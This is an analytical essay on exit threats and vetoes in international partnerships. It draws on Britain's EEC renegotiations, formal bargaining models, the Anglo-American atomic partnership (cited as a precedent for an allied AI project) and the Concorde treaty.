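Membership of an organisation can protect a state from its partners' threats, as Carnegie found for the WTO. It also lets the state threaten its partners, either by saying it will leave or by staying and refusing consent to decisions they want. Britain tried both within ten years in the European Economic Community (EEC), which later became the European Union (EU). Harold Wilson's Labour government threatened to leave in 1974, and Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government, elected in 1979, held up decisions. Both complained that Britain paid too much into the common budget.

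### Wilson's threat to leave

Britain joined in January 1973, after France had twice vetoed its entry in the 1960s. The founding members had written the budget rules without Britain, and the rules suited it badly. Customs duties on goods from outside the EEC went into the common budget, and Britain imported a lot from the Commonwealth. Most of the money went to farmers, and Britain had relatively few.

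In its manifesto of February 1974, Labour promised to renegotiate Britain's terms of membership and warned that if the talks failed, it would not regard the treaty obligations as binding. *The 1974-75 UK Renegotiation of EEC Membership and Referendum* (Miller, 2015) describes how the foreign secretary, James Callaghan, told the other governments that April that failure could lead to a negotiated withdrawal. He expected Britain to be paying over 19 per cent of the Community's budget within a few years, while producing only about 16.5 per cent of its output.

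The others offered little at first. Labour had no majority and a second election was coming, so any concession might have gone to a government that was about to fall. Serious bargaining began after Wilson narrowly won that election in October. The French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, rejected reforming the budget to suit Britain, according to the World Economic Forum (2015). But in Dublin in March 1975 the nine governments agreed on a "correcting mechanism" that would refund part of a member's payments if they were too high for the size of its economy. The European Council (1975), the meeting of heads of government, capped the refund at 250 million units of account, and Wilson told Parliament that Britain could get back up to £125 million a year. His cabinet accepted the new terms by 16 votes to 7. In June, 67 per cent of voters in a referendum chose to stay.

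In *Veto Power*, Slapin (2011) treats this as a successful exit threat and puts the budget deal at over £100 million a year. Britain never received any of that money. To qualify for a refund, a member needed income per head below 85 per cent of the Community average, growth below 120 per cent of the average, and payments more than 10 per cent above its share of total output (Mourlon-Druol, *The UK's EU Vote*, 2015). Even before the referendum, a Treasury minister expected no refund for 1975–76 (Hansard, 1975). Another minister confirmed that Britain had still received nothing by March 1979 because its payments were not yet high enough to meet the last condition (Hansard, 1979).

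Britain won better access for New Zealand butter. The Luxembourg research centre CVCE (1997) also counts a new regional development fund among Wilson's gains, but Mourlon-Druol gives Ireland and Italy most of the credit for it. He considers the results largely cosmetic and thinks Wilson and Callaghan had wanted to stay in the EEC all along. If so, they mainly needed terms they could recommend to voters, and the other member states could grant those without giving up much.

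### Thatcher's obstruction

Thatcher had a veto to use partly because of an earlier French walkout. In 1965 Charles de Gaulle pulled France out of the Community's joint decision-making for half a year to stop an institutional reform. Schneider and Cederman (1994) describe in *The change of tide in political cooperation* how the walkout helped persuade the other members to keep requiring unanimity for crucial decisions.

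Transitional limits had held down Britain's payments in its first years of membership, and the full bill became clear only around the time Thatcher took office. At a summit in Dublin in late 1979 she demanded a large reduction. At one point the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, pretended to be asleep, and the French had their cars waiting outside with the engines running to show that their offer was final. Thatcher gave way but raised the demand again at later summits.

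By 1984 the other members needed Britain's consent, because the Community was running short of money and could raise more only if every member ratified a higher ceiling on contributions from value added tax (VAT). The European Council settled the ceiling and Britain's rebate together at Fontainebleau that June. Britain would receive 1,000 million ECU, the Community's currency unit, for 1984. From 1985 it would get back 66 per cent of the gap between its share of VAT payments and its share of Community spending.

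*Discussion of Budgetary Imbalances at Fontainebleau* (1984), a telegram from UKREP Brussels, Britain's mission to the Community, describes the haggling over Britain's refund. Thatcher argued for more than 70 per cent. The French president, François Mitterrand, at first refused to go above 60, and the Germans stopped at 65. Thatcher decided that two thirds was the most she could get, and the meeting settled on 66 per cent. Only France, Germany and Britain had much influence on the result. Germany won a one-third discount on its share of the refund, so the other members had to pay more.

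The members that paid also gained from the agreement. A speech recorded by the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (1984), welcomed it because it opened the way to more revenue, and so to admitting new members. Britain kept up the pressure afterwards. According to Hansard (1984), it would pay its share of some extra funding for that year only if its refund for 1983 was released.

Thatcher's deal was also better protected than Wilson's, whose mechanism was due to expire in 1980. Her refund would last as long as the new VAT ceiling, and she pointed out that the other members could not change the ceiling without unanimous agreement.

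### The exit-veto game

Slapin built a game to explain when a dissatisfied member threatens to leave and when it blocks decisions. Policies lie on a line from 0, the status quo, to 1, the greatest possible change. A reluctant state prefers a policy L near the status quo, and an ambitious state prefers a policy I further along. (In the earlier game of exit and voice, L stood for the value of a member's continued membership.) Each state's loss is the distance between its preferred policy and the one they adopt. If the reluctant state leaves, each can follow its own preferred policy, but the ambitious state loses C1 and the reluctant state loses C2. These losses include damage to a government's reputation and anger among its voters.

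Suppose L is 0.2 and I is 0.8. The reluctant state loses 0.2 under the status quo. If it has a veto, it will therefore accept any policy up to 0.4, which is as far from its ideal as the status quo is. The ambitious state makes the proposal, so it chooses 0.4. If the reluctant state has no veto and stays, the policy is 0.8 and it loses 0.6.

| Reluctant state's exit cost (C2) | Ambitious state's cost if it leaves (C1) | What happens | Reluctant state loses | Ambitious state loses |
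|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | It gets a veto and stays; the policy is 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | It gets no veto and leaves | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | It gets no veto and stays; the policy is 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

When C2 is 0.3, the reluctant state would rather leave than accept 0.8, but would rather accept 0.4 than leave. The ambitious state can therefore keep it by conceding a veto, and loses 0.4 by doing so. It concedes the veto if it would lose 0.5 from a departure, and lets the reluctant state leave if it would lose only 0.3. When C2 is 0.7, the reluctant state will stay whatever happens, so the ambitious state concedes nothing. In the game of Clark and colleagues, the conditions for a concession were also dependence on the member and a believable exit.

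The veto is worth little if the others can go on without the objector. They can then tell it to accept their policy or leave, and a state that would lose a lot by leaving has to accept. An exit option can therefore harm such a state. If nobody could leave or be left behind, the reluctant state in the last row could refuse everything above 0.4. But the ambitious state can exclude it, so it ends up worse off than under the status quo.

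Asking for too much can also be a mistake. In an appendix, Slapin let the reluctant state make the proposal, and it would choose 0.2. That would leave the ambitious state 0.6 worse off, so with C1 at 0.5 it would prefer a departure.

The ambitious state also decides whether to concede a veto on one decision or on all future decisions. It prefers a permanent veto if it expects to be the reluctant state on some later question, because it will then want the same protection.

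Slapin's evidence from 1974 suggests that leaving would have done little harm to Wilson's government. In a survey that spring, only 33 per cent of British respondents thought membership was a good thing, and 68 per cent said they would be relieved or indifferent if Britain left. Britain could also have rejoined the European Free Trade Association, a looser group it had only just left. The other member states had more to lose, since Denmark might have followed Britain out. The German foreign minister called keeping Britain in "almost a matter of life or death" for the Community.

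When Thatcher came to power, trade with EEC countries had risen from 33 to about 43 per cent of British trade, and her voters were friendlier to membership than Labour's, so a threat to leave would have been harder to believe. But the other members were also trading more with Britain, so they still had good reason to keep it in. Slapin placed the 1984 settlement in the first row of the table, with a permanent veto. On his account, Germany foresaw that it might want to block a monetary union if the terms were bad, and France foresaw that it might need to protect its farm subsidies when Spain and Portugal joined.

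He inferred these motives from the two countries' interests, but the Fontainebleau agreement suggests a simpler one. The other members wanted a bigger budget, which needed Britain's signature. Britain was also a large net contributor, so excluding it would have made the shortage of money worse.

### When the others could go on alone

In 1978 France and Germany planned the European Monetary System to limit movements between members' exchange rates. Callaghan, by then prime minister, had doubts, partly because he feared its effect on the pound. But he later wrote that there seemed "little doubt that France and Germany would go ahead" without Britain. Ireland's decision to take part isolated him further. Britain stayed out of the exchange-rate mechanism at the centre of the scheme but could not stop the others from creating it.

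Slapin, like Schneider and Cederman, treats this as a case in which the threat of exclusion weakened Britain. In the game's terms, it seems closest to the second row of the table. Britain lost its influence over the scheme but didn't have to accept a policy it disliked, because staying out of one part of the Community's work did it much less harm than leaving altogether would have.

The Single European Act of 1986, which set out to complete the internal market, is closer to the last row of the table. Thatcher wanted the market but opposed more majority voting, which would take away Britain's veto over the market's rules. France and Germany threatened to make the treaty without Britain, and she gave in. If excluded, Britain would have lost a share in the internal market, the part of the project it valued most.

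Soon after Fontainebleau, Thatcher was just as determined, but her veto was weaker. The other members had needed Britain to ratify an increase in the Community's VAT ceiling, but now they could at least threaten to sign a separate treaty among themselves. The strength of a partner's veto therefore depends on what the others can do without that partner on the question at issue.

Later treaties made it easier for members to go ahead without one that objected. Since the Treaty of Amsterdam of 1997, a group of members has been able to use the EU's institutions for closer cooperation that binds only the group. Slapin expected this to weaken vetoes. He expected the same of the right to withdraw in the Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in 2009, because members that wanted to go further could dare a reluctant one to leave.

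### When the others doubt the threat

Slapin assumed that each side knows the other's exit costs. Schneider and Cederman thought that uncertainty about whether a reluctant state would leave was the main source of that state's leverage, and of the repeated stops and starts in European integration. In their model, a strong reluctant state would leave if refused and a weak one would back down, but the ambitious side cannot tell which it faces.

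The ambitious side should concede at once if the probability that it faces a strong state is above (m − l)/(m − e), where m is its payoff from the ambitious policy, l its payoff from the modest one, and e its payoff if the other state leaves. In the first row of the table these are 0, −0.4 and −0.5, so the threshold is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Compared with conceding, refusing gains the ambitious side 0.4 if the threat is a bluff and loses it 0.1 if the threat is real, so it should refuse unless it is at least 80 per cent sure that the threat is real. If its payoff from a departure were −2, the threshold would fall to 0.2. The same formula gives the 1/L rule for bluffs when applied to the payoffs in the game of Clark and colleagues.

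A state can make its threat credible by committing itself in public. With an exit cost of 0.7, the reluctant state in the last row would rather stay. But suppose its leaders have promised voters better terms and would lose another 0.4 by backing down. They would then lose 1.0 in all by staying on the ambitious side's terms, so they would leave. If the exit cost were 1.2, they would still back down.

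If the ambitious side thinks the reluctant state is equally likely to be strong or weak, then in equilibrium a strong state always demands the modest policy and a weak one does so one time in four. The ambitious side refuses half of these demands. As a result, one negotiation in four ends in a departure, in which the reluctant state loses 0.7 and the ambitious side loses 0.5. Under the modest policy, they would have lost only 0.2 and 0.4, respectively. With full information, the ambitious side would always concede to a strong state, so these departures could not happen.

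This account fits 1974 fairly well. Schneider and Cederman argue that Schmidt conceded because he was unsure whether Wilson would take Britain out. If Mourlon-Druol is right that Wilson always wanted to stay, the threat came more from the referendum than from Wilson, since neither leader could be certain of the result.

The account fits the cases of exclusion less well. Schneider and Cederman assumed that the ambitious side always prefers the modest policy to a departure, so in their model it can never credibly threaten to exclude anyone. They explained the 1978 case by saying that France and Germany had convinced Callaghan that they would gain a lot by going ahead alone. They accepted that a fuller model would let both sides bluff. They also classed the budget dispute of 1979–84 as a threat to leave the Community, but the behaviour they described, such as refusing to agree to another summit,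 is closer to the obstruction that Slapin saw.

Neither side has tested its model statistically. Schneider and Cederman offer their cases as illustrations and quote the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik's view that democratic governments find it very hard to hide what their own voters will accept. Slapin admits that nobody can measure exit costs precisely enough to say when a state has crossed one of the thresholds in his game.

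### Cameron and the vote to leave

In *Exit Costs, Veto Rights, and Integration*, an earlier version of his argument, Slapin (2007) thought it very unlikely that any member would leave the EU altogether, but Britain voted to leave in 2016.

David Cameron, the Conservative prime minister, followed Wilson's plan closely. He promised to renegotiate and then hold a referendum, and after winning the 2015 election he asked for limits on benefits for EU migrants and an exemption from the goal of "ever closer union". Miller noted that other members were reluctant to change the treaties for Britain when its voters might leave anyway. Wilson's partners had held back for a similar reason between the two elections of 1974. When a threat to leave depends on a later vote, a concession can seem wasted because the other members may make it and still lose the member.

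Mourlon-Druol warned in 2015 that Cameron's demands on migration were more detailed than Wilson's had been, so voters would more easily see whether he had got what he asked for. In February 2016 the other member states granted the exemption and allowed Britain to restrict some benefits for newly arrived workers, but did not allow it to limit their number. The deal would take effect only if Britain stayed. In June, 52 per cent voted to leave, and Britain left in January 2020.

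In Slapin's game, a member leaves when the others would rather lose it than make the concessions needed to keep it. The others may have made that choice over the free movement of workers, which they valued highly. In Schneider and Cederman's model, a member may also leave because the others underestimated the risk that it would. It is impossible to tell from the outcome alone which explanation is right, and neither model includes voters who reject terms that their own government has accepted. Schneider and Cederman did model threats based on ratification, but in that version a defeat at home preserves the status quo, whereas in the referendums of 1975 and 2016 a defeat meant leaving.

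### A union of laws and a shared machine

The EEC was a customs union whose members also made laws together, and a technology project differs from it in several ways that affect threats to leave or veto. Slapin's comparisons suggest which differences matter. The United States could not stop other countries from adopting the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases by opposing it, because they could go ahead without the United States. At the WTO, which members very rarely leave, even small countries have been able to block new trade rules.

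When a member blocks a new law, the old laws usually stay in force, which is why the Community could tolerate years of British obstruction until it began to run out of money. Partners who have half built an aircraft cannot wait as easily. They must keep paying engineers while they argue, and the design may be out of date before they agree. Obstruction should therefore hurt a joint project sooner, especially if the project faces a rival.

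A union can also exempt one member from a policy, as the EU exempted Britain and Denmark from the single currency. This is harder when partners are building a machine together, since they cannot fit an engine for some and leave it out for others. When Britain left the EU, the remaining members lost a contributor and some trade, but their laws and institutions continued to work, whereas a project that loses its only engine builder may have to stop.

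Slapin's reason for granting a permanent veto is also weaker in a technology project. EU members decide on farming, money, borders and much else, so a government that wants change on one issue can expect to resist it on another. Partners building one machine have fewer issues to decide, and the same partner may be the one seeking change on most of them. That partner has less reason to give the others a veto to protect itself later, and is more likely to do so because it needs something only they can supply.

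## The American and British atomic bomb partnership, 1940–1958

In August 1943 the United States gave Britain a veto over the use of the atomic bomb, although by then it could have built the bomb without British help. Less than five years later Britain gave up the veto. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an American-led allied AI project. The atomic partnership is the nearest precedent for that project because it is the closest historical case of a coalition with a decisive technical lead.

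### Britain's early lead

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need about a kilogram of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Scientists had assumed that it would take tons. *Crucial?* (Lee, 2022) describes how their estimate made a bomb look possible and gave British scientists a stronger voice in discussions with the Americans. In the summer of 1941 a government committee known as MAUD concluded that a bomb was feasible but very costly. Churchill and his chiefs of staff had accepted its advice by September, which made Britain the first state to decide to acquire the weapon.

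American research was less urgent and less organised than British research. Brown recounts in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that Roosevelt's chief science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, at first wondered whether to continue it at all. After they had studied the MAUD report, Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British showed no enthusiasm. They believed they were ahead in the science and, in Brown's view, failed to see how limited their economic means were.

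Lord Cherwell, the physicist who advised Churchill, had already argued that whoever owned a plant for enriching uranium could dictate terms to the rest of the world. However much he trusted a neighbour, he did not want to be "completely at his mercy", so he advised against pressing the Americans to do the work. Cherwell had foreseen a hold-up, but staying out of a joint project did not stop the Americans from building their own plants. A year later Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant, and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned that the country's pioneering research was "a dwindling asset".

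The asset was dwindling partly because it consisted of knowledge. A partner can switch off a machine or stop delivering ore, but it cannot withdraw knowledge it has shared. Suppose a project is worth 100 to the lead partner with a certain idea and 60 without it. If the idea's owner has no other use for it and the two sides split the gain of 40 equally, the owner can get 20. Once the owner has explained the idea, the project is worth 100 whether the owner stays or leaves, so it can no longer get anything for the idea. It can then withhold only what it learns later, or the people who are good at using the idea. If its scientists' further work would add another 10, it can still get 5.

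The owner of an idea would therefore do best to agree terms before explaining it, though the other side may not see its value until it has heard the explanation. Britain told the Americans what the MAUD Committee had found before the two governments had agreed any terms, then turned down the joint project in which it might have agreed them.

### How much the Americans needed Britain

In June 1942 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to share information without restriction, but nobody wrote the agreement down. The International Churchill Society (2013) observes that this allowed the Americans running the project to be ignorant of the policy, or to pretend they were.

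By December the Americans were moving from research to production. The committee of officers and scientists that oversaw the work expected it to cost about $400 million. This included $150 million for a diffusion plant to separate uranium-235 and $100 million for reactors to make plutonium, the other material for a bomb. Its report to the government, the National Security Archive's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), also estimated what the United States would lose if the British and Canadians stopped cooperating:

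- Britain was developing its own diffusion process, but the Americans had decided not to wait for its trials. Losing contact would hinder them only slightly.
- A British-run group in Canada had great expertise in heavy water, which some reactors need. Its departure would be a disadvantage, but not a fatal one.
- Canada might refuse to deliver heavy water from a plant at Trail, in British Columbia. That plant would make half a ton a month from the summer of 1943, and American plants would make at least four times as much by January 1944.
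- Canada might also withhold uranium ore. The committee believed it had secured enough for the existing programme, but could not say whether the United States could supply itself until it knew more about deposits in Colorado.

By these estimates, the United States did not depend on Britain enough to make a concession in Clark and colleagues' game. Britain did not plan to build production plants during the war, so American information about such plants would not help it defeat Germany. Limiting the number of people with access also improved secrecy. Wellerstein (2012), in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*, adds that Bush and Conant suspected the British of wanting the information for postwar commerce and prestige.

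The committee considered either ending all exchange or sharing everything, but recommended that each side receive only what it could use immediately. The British would learn nothing about bomb design and only the basic science of plutonium. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the President’s Special Assistant (Hopkins)* (February 1943), Churchill complained that the American War Department was asking for the results of British experiments while refusing to give any information about its own.

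### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill settled the dispute at Quebec on 19 August 1943. The *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943) committed the two countries never to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or passing information to anyone else. It set up a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian to agree the programme of work and allocate scarce materials. Scientists working on the same part of the project would exchange information fully, but exchanges about the design and operation of large plants would need special arrangements approved by the committee.

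In return, Churchill let the American president decide Britain's share of any postwar industrial or commercial benefits. This concession addressed the suspicion that Bush and Conant had voiced about British motives.

Britain had no prospect of building a bomb alone during the war, and the Americans hardly needed British help, so the models would have predicted an American refusal if the bomb had been the only matter between the two countries. But the American committee had noted that its advice left aside other relations with Britain. Roosevelt was fighting a wider war in which Britain was his closest ally, and Wellerstein credits Churchill with persuading him. A partner that is weak inside a project can therefore win good terms if the project belongs to a larger relationship that the other side values. Those terms are only as secure as that relationship, and in this case they also depended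 heavily on Roosevelt and Churchill.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American programme, the Manhattan Project, disliked sharing information with the British. The historian Robert Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein's article, wrote that the clause about large plants gave Groves the wording he needed to withhold what he wanted. The British remained almost completely shut out of Hanford, where the plutonium reactors were, though their senior scientist, James Chadwick, visited once. But a British team joined the laboratory at Los Alamos, where the bomb was being developed, and learned a great deal about plutonium.

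Historians still disagree about how much this team and its predecessors contributed. Lee quotes the project's official history, which called the British contribution "in no sense vital", and remarks that British writers have tended to overstate their country's role and Americans to understate it. Wellerstein thinks the team made major contributions at Los Alamos. These judgements may be compatible, because a contribution can be large without being indispensable. But Britain could have gained much leverage from a threat to leave only if its contribution had been indispensable.

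### Plants, people and ore

The American plants were about as specific as an investment can be, but they were on American soil and the United States held the residual control rights. Britain could interfere with them only by limiting their supply of ore.

Britain had mainly contributed ideas and people. After the war, its scientists went home with what they had learned at Los Alamos. The Americans could not take back that knowledge, just as the British could not take back the Frisch–Peierls calculation. Shared knowledge therefore gave Britain little leverage inside the partnership, but British scientists could still use it to build their own bomb. One member of the British team, Klaus Fuchs, had also passed it to the Soviet Union, so Conant's worry about secrecy turned out to be justified.

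Britain's right of consent was weaker than it looked because, unlike Thatcher's veto in 1984, it had no legal force. The United States had the bombs and the aircraft, and only its promise prevented it from using them without asking. Britain agreed in July 1945 to the use of the bomb against Japan, so the promise was never tested.

Uranium ore was different because the Americans could not use what Britain stored. In June 1944 the two governments set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium outside their own territories. State Department minutes record Groves describing the Trust's policy as exclusive control of all deposits, wherever they were. The most important mine was in the Belgian Congo, and that September Belgium agreed to give the two countries control over its uranium. From July 1946 Britain and the United States divided new ore equally. The British programme had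 barely begun, so its share piled up while the American plants ran short, and ore was the only thing the United States badly needed that Britain could still withhold.

### Promises that Britain could not enforce

Churchill had tried to extend the partnership beyond the war. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home at Hyde Park, the two men initialled an aide-mémoire, a short record of their conversation. It provided for full collaboration on atomic energy for military and commercial purposes to continue after the defeat of Japan, unless both governments agreed to end it.

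Brown writes that Roosevelt never disclosed this document to any member of his government. A few days after it was written, Bush wrote in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Atomic Archive, 1944) that he was disturbed to find that the president had apparently discussed post-war atomic relations with Churchill without his American advisers. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible officials had no authenticated copy and had to ask the British for one. Churchill enclosed a photograph of the British text in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

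In November 1945 the new American and British leaders, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, joined the Canadian prime minister in signing a memorandum that called for "full and effective cooperation". That commitment did not last long. According to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a history that Arneson, a State Department official, wrote for colleagues, Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and the Americans doubted that they should help put such plants in a country so exposed to attack. They also pointed out that the United Nations Charter might require them to register a new agreement while governments at the United Nations were discussing international control of atomic energy.

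Attlee replied that Britain had voluntarily given up its own atomic projects during the war and was now entitled to American help. He complained that the Americans cooperated on raw materials, which benefited them, but much less on sharing the information Britain would gain from. Truman answered that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him it meant designs for atomic plants.

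Attlee's complaint is a clear case of hold-up, though Britain's investment was unusual because it consisted of going without its own large plants and the experience of running them. In the preamble to the Quebec Agreement, the two governments had agreed that duplicating such plants on both sides of the Atlantic would be wasteful, and Britain accepted the resulting division of work. When the war ended, the United States had the plants and the experience, and the agreement left postwar arrangements almost entirely open.

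Congress ended most of the remaining cooperation with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it. The Act moved the American programme from the army to a civilian commission. Early drafts allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries, but after the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada in February 1946, the section on "Dissemination of Information" became one on "Control of Information". The final Act made it a crime, punishable by death, to communicate restricted data, including data on civilian uses. It contained no exception for Britain. The wartime agreements were still secret, and the congressional committee responsible for atomic energy did not begin work until 1947.

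Britain had no good remedy. No court could hear its case, and the Senate had never approved either wartime agreement, so American officials treated the Act as overriding both. Appealing to American voters would have meant publishing secret documents. As late as October 1949, a British minister told Parliament that atomic cooperation "is not regulated by formal agreements" (Hansard, 1949). The Quebec text appeared as a British government paper only in 1954, although UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943) now lists it as a treaty that took effect on the day of signature. Britain also could not retaliate by taking back the science it had shared, so its only means of pressure was to keep its half of the ore.

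### Ore for information

By late 1947 the United States was seriously short of uranium ore. An official of the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission later told two senators that parts of its operation would have had to close without a new arrangement. Britain held about 3,200 tons of ore. Members of Congress had by then learned about the equal split and the British right of consent, and they disliked both.

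Some of them wanted to make uranium a condition of Marshall aid, the American programme for European recovery. Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, opposed this. In the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947), he argued that no British government could sell such an important asset for a sum that would hardly affect its financial crisis. But in a telegram, Lovett (1947) asked that the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, be told that the talks had to start early because members of Congress were concerned about uranium in connection with the aid programme. The British could infer that the aid might be at risk if the talks failed.

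The British negotiators arrived in December with orders not to ship any of the stockpile. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told Congress that the Americans persuaded them by describing the shortage frankly and arguing that no part of the Western world could feel secure if the shortage held back American bomb production. The British went home midway through the talks and returned ready to agree.

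The governments recorded the result on 7 January 1948 as a *modus vivendi*, an interim arrangement that needed no vote in the Senate. It cancelled the Quebec Agreement, which ended Britain's right of consent but also freed Britain from the clause that let the president decide British commercial rights. The United States would receive all the Congo's output for 1948 and 1949, plus 250 tons already on the way to Britain. If the American reserve fell below an agreed minimum, British stocks would make up the difference.

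The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1948, Volume I* gives the quantities that each side could claim:

| Purpose | United States | Britain, to the end of 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| Ore for new reactors | 370 tons a year, for one reactor | 600 tons, for two reactors |
| Total requirement for each year | 2,547 tons, including the new reactor | No annual figure |
| Ore being processed | 2,800 tons | 770 tons |
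| Reserve | 2,547 tons, falling to 2,176 by the end of 1949 | 660 tons |

The British entries add up to 2,030 tons, about 1,170 less than the stockpile. If the Americans took all the surplus and Britain used the rest as planned, Britain would be left with a reserve of 660 tons, about a fifth of what it had held. Lovett gave the senators a similar figure.

In return, Britain received information in nine agreed areas, as far as the McMahon Act allowed. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) mention radiation safety and chemical extraction as examples. Lovett told Congress that the terms were "heavily loaded in our favor" and that the United States would learn more than it gave. He had reason to tell Congress this, but Arneson's later account for colleagues similarly records that the United States consistently got most of the ore and restricted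 information more than Britain would have liked.

Britain seems to have received little for its ore, considering how badly the Americans needed it. One reason is that withholding the ore would have hurt Britain too, because it relied on American bombs for protection against the Soviet Union. In the terms of the bargaining models, Britain's payoff from a breakdown was low even though it held the ore. Britain also needed Marshall aid, and much of the stockpile exceeded what its own programme could use for years.

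The McMahon Act probably also strengthened the American negotiators' position, although Congress had not passed it for that purpose. The negotiators could not legally offer plant designs for any amount of ore, so the British had no reason to hold out for the designs. A public promise to voters can help a negotiator in much the same way.

The loss of the right of consent soon mattered, because American bombers arrived in Britain during the Berlin airlift of 1948 with no agreed rule about when they could attack from British bases. In 1950, during the Korean War, Attlee flew to Washington to seek reassurance about the use of atomic bombs. Truman seemed willing to promise to obtain British consent, but Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, stopped him, and Attlee came home without a firm written commitment.

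### What produced the 1958 agreement

By then Britain was building its own bomb. In October 1946 Bevin, angry after a telephone call with the American secretary of state, had declared that Britain must have one with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". The government secretly decided to build it in January 1947, and told Washington about the work in March 1948, two months after the *modus vivendi*. When the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Britain pressed for complete collaboration. But the Americans had already got what they wanted from the *modus vivendi*, and Fuchs's exposure in February 1950 ended any small chance of a joint programme.

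Churchill returned to office in 1951 and travelled to Washington in January 1952, expecting to shame the Americans into sharing what they had made "so largely on our initiative". He achieved nothing tangible. His argument about fairness may have been a good one, but Britain had handed over its contribution ten years earlier and could no longer withhold it.

Britain tested its first bomb that October. The United States exploded a far more powerful thermonuclear device a month later, and for years Britain's bomb brought it little help from Washington. President Eisenhower thought the McMahon Act too strict on allies, but his adviser on atomic affairs, Lewis Strauss, was less willing to share. The first real progress came in the summer of 1956, when Britain's new bombers were entering service and the US Air Force decided to share some of its target plans with the Royal Air Force. The Suez crisis,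 in which the United States opposed a British and French attack on Egypt, then interrupted the talks.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and Americans felt vulnerable to Soviet missiles. Harold Macmillan, the new British prime minister and a wartime friend of Eisenhower's, wrote to suggest that the two countries pool their efforts. He soon went to Washington, and by the end of the month Eisenhower had promised to encourage close collaboration between their scientists. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. It allows them to exchange nuclear materials, technology and information, and is far more comprehensive than any similar agreement the United States has with another country.

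Sputnik explains the timing of the agreement much better than Britain's hydrogen bomb does, because it gave the Americans a reason to want more from their allies. Britain first successfully tested a true thermonuclear design in November 1957, after Eisenhower had given his undertaking. Britain had already had an atomic bomb for five years, but that had not been enough by itself to win the agreement.

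But Eisenhower could not carry out his promise until Congress changed the law. The amended Act of 1958 allowed the United States to share sensitive weapon design information only with an ally that had already made substantial progress of its own. Only Britain qualified, and by then it had carried out a second successful thermonuclear test, in April. It also had designs that the Americans had not seen, so for the first time since 1941 it had new knowledge to offer in return.

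Britain might have waited much longer for an agreement without Sputnik, and it would probably have received much less if it had not built its own weapons. France's case suggests that having weapons was not enough, even after the law had changed. France tested an atomic bomb in 1960, but the United States did not offer it an agreement as broad as Britain's.

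## Concorde and Airbus: one project Britain could not leave and one it did

When the United States cut off atomic cooperation in 1946, Britain had no court to turn to. With Concorde, the supersonic airliner it was building with France, Britain was the partner that wanted to leave. Leaving would have broken a treaty, and Britain's own lawyers expected France to sue and win. Harold Wilson's Labour government doubted that either Concorde or the European Airbus, a project with France and West Germany, would make money. It tried to cancel Concorde within days of taking office in October 1964, but was still paying for it when it lost power in 1970. It left Airbus in 1969 with much less trouble, because the other partners found ways to manage without the British government.

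### A treaty without an exit

Neither Britain nor France could easily build a supersonic airliner alone. The French lawyer Touscoz (1965), in *La coopération aéronautique franco-britannique*, explained that France made good airframes but had fallen behind in powerful jet engines, while Britain was already developing a suitable engine, the Olympus. The two governments signed a treaty in London on 29 November 1962. The UK Government's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963) has seven short articles:

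- Article 1: The two countries share the work, the governments' spending and the proceeds of sales equally, and are equally responsible for the project as a whole. They measure the shares by the cost of the work done in each country, before tax.
- Article 2: The governments approve the agreements their firms have already made. The British Aircraft Corporation (BAC) and Sud Aviation will build the airframe, and Bristol Siddeley and SNECMA the engine.
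- Article 3: The plans include a medium-range and a long-range version, and the engine firms develop one engine jointly.
- Article 4: The firms set up integrated organisations to carry out the project.
- Article 5: A standing committee of officials from both countries supervises progress and proposes measures to the governments.
- Article 6: Both sides make every effort to complete the programme, with equal attention to the two versions.
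- Article 7: The agreement takes effect on the day of signature.

Sud Aviation took 60 per cent of the airframe and Bristol Siddeley 60 per cent of the engine. Each country had its own assembly line, but each part came from only one country, so neither could finish an aircraft without the other. The treaty's brevity caused some arguments. Article 1 required equal sharing "as strictly as possible", which the French took to mean as precisely as the firms' existing accounts allowed, while the British wanted special accounts.

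The treaty does not mention withdrawal, a limit on costs or a way to settle disputes. Six unpublished annexes covered matters such as the timetable and the division of work, but Touscoz found that they allowed only small adjustments and gave neither side a right to leave. In Hansard (1973), a minister confirmed that the treaty had no break clause and did not define when a change to the aircraft would count as a redesign.

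In Hart's coal mine example, a gap in the contract let the mine's owner choose which coal to supply. The gap in the Concorde treaty, however, left neither government free to withdraw, because a treaty normally binds its parties until they agree to end it. The gap therefore favoured whichever government wanted to continue.

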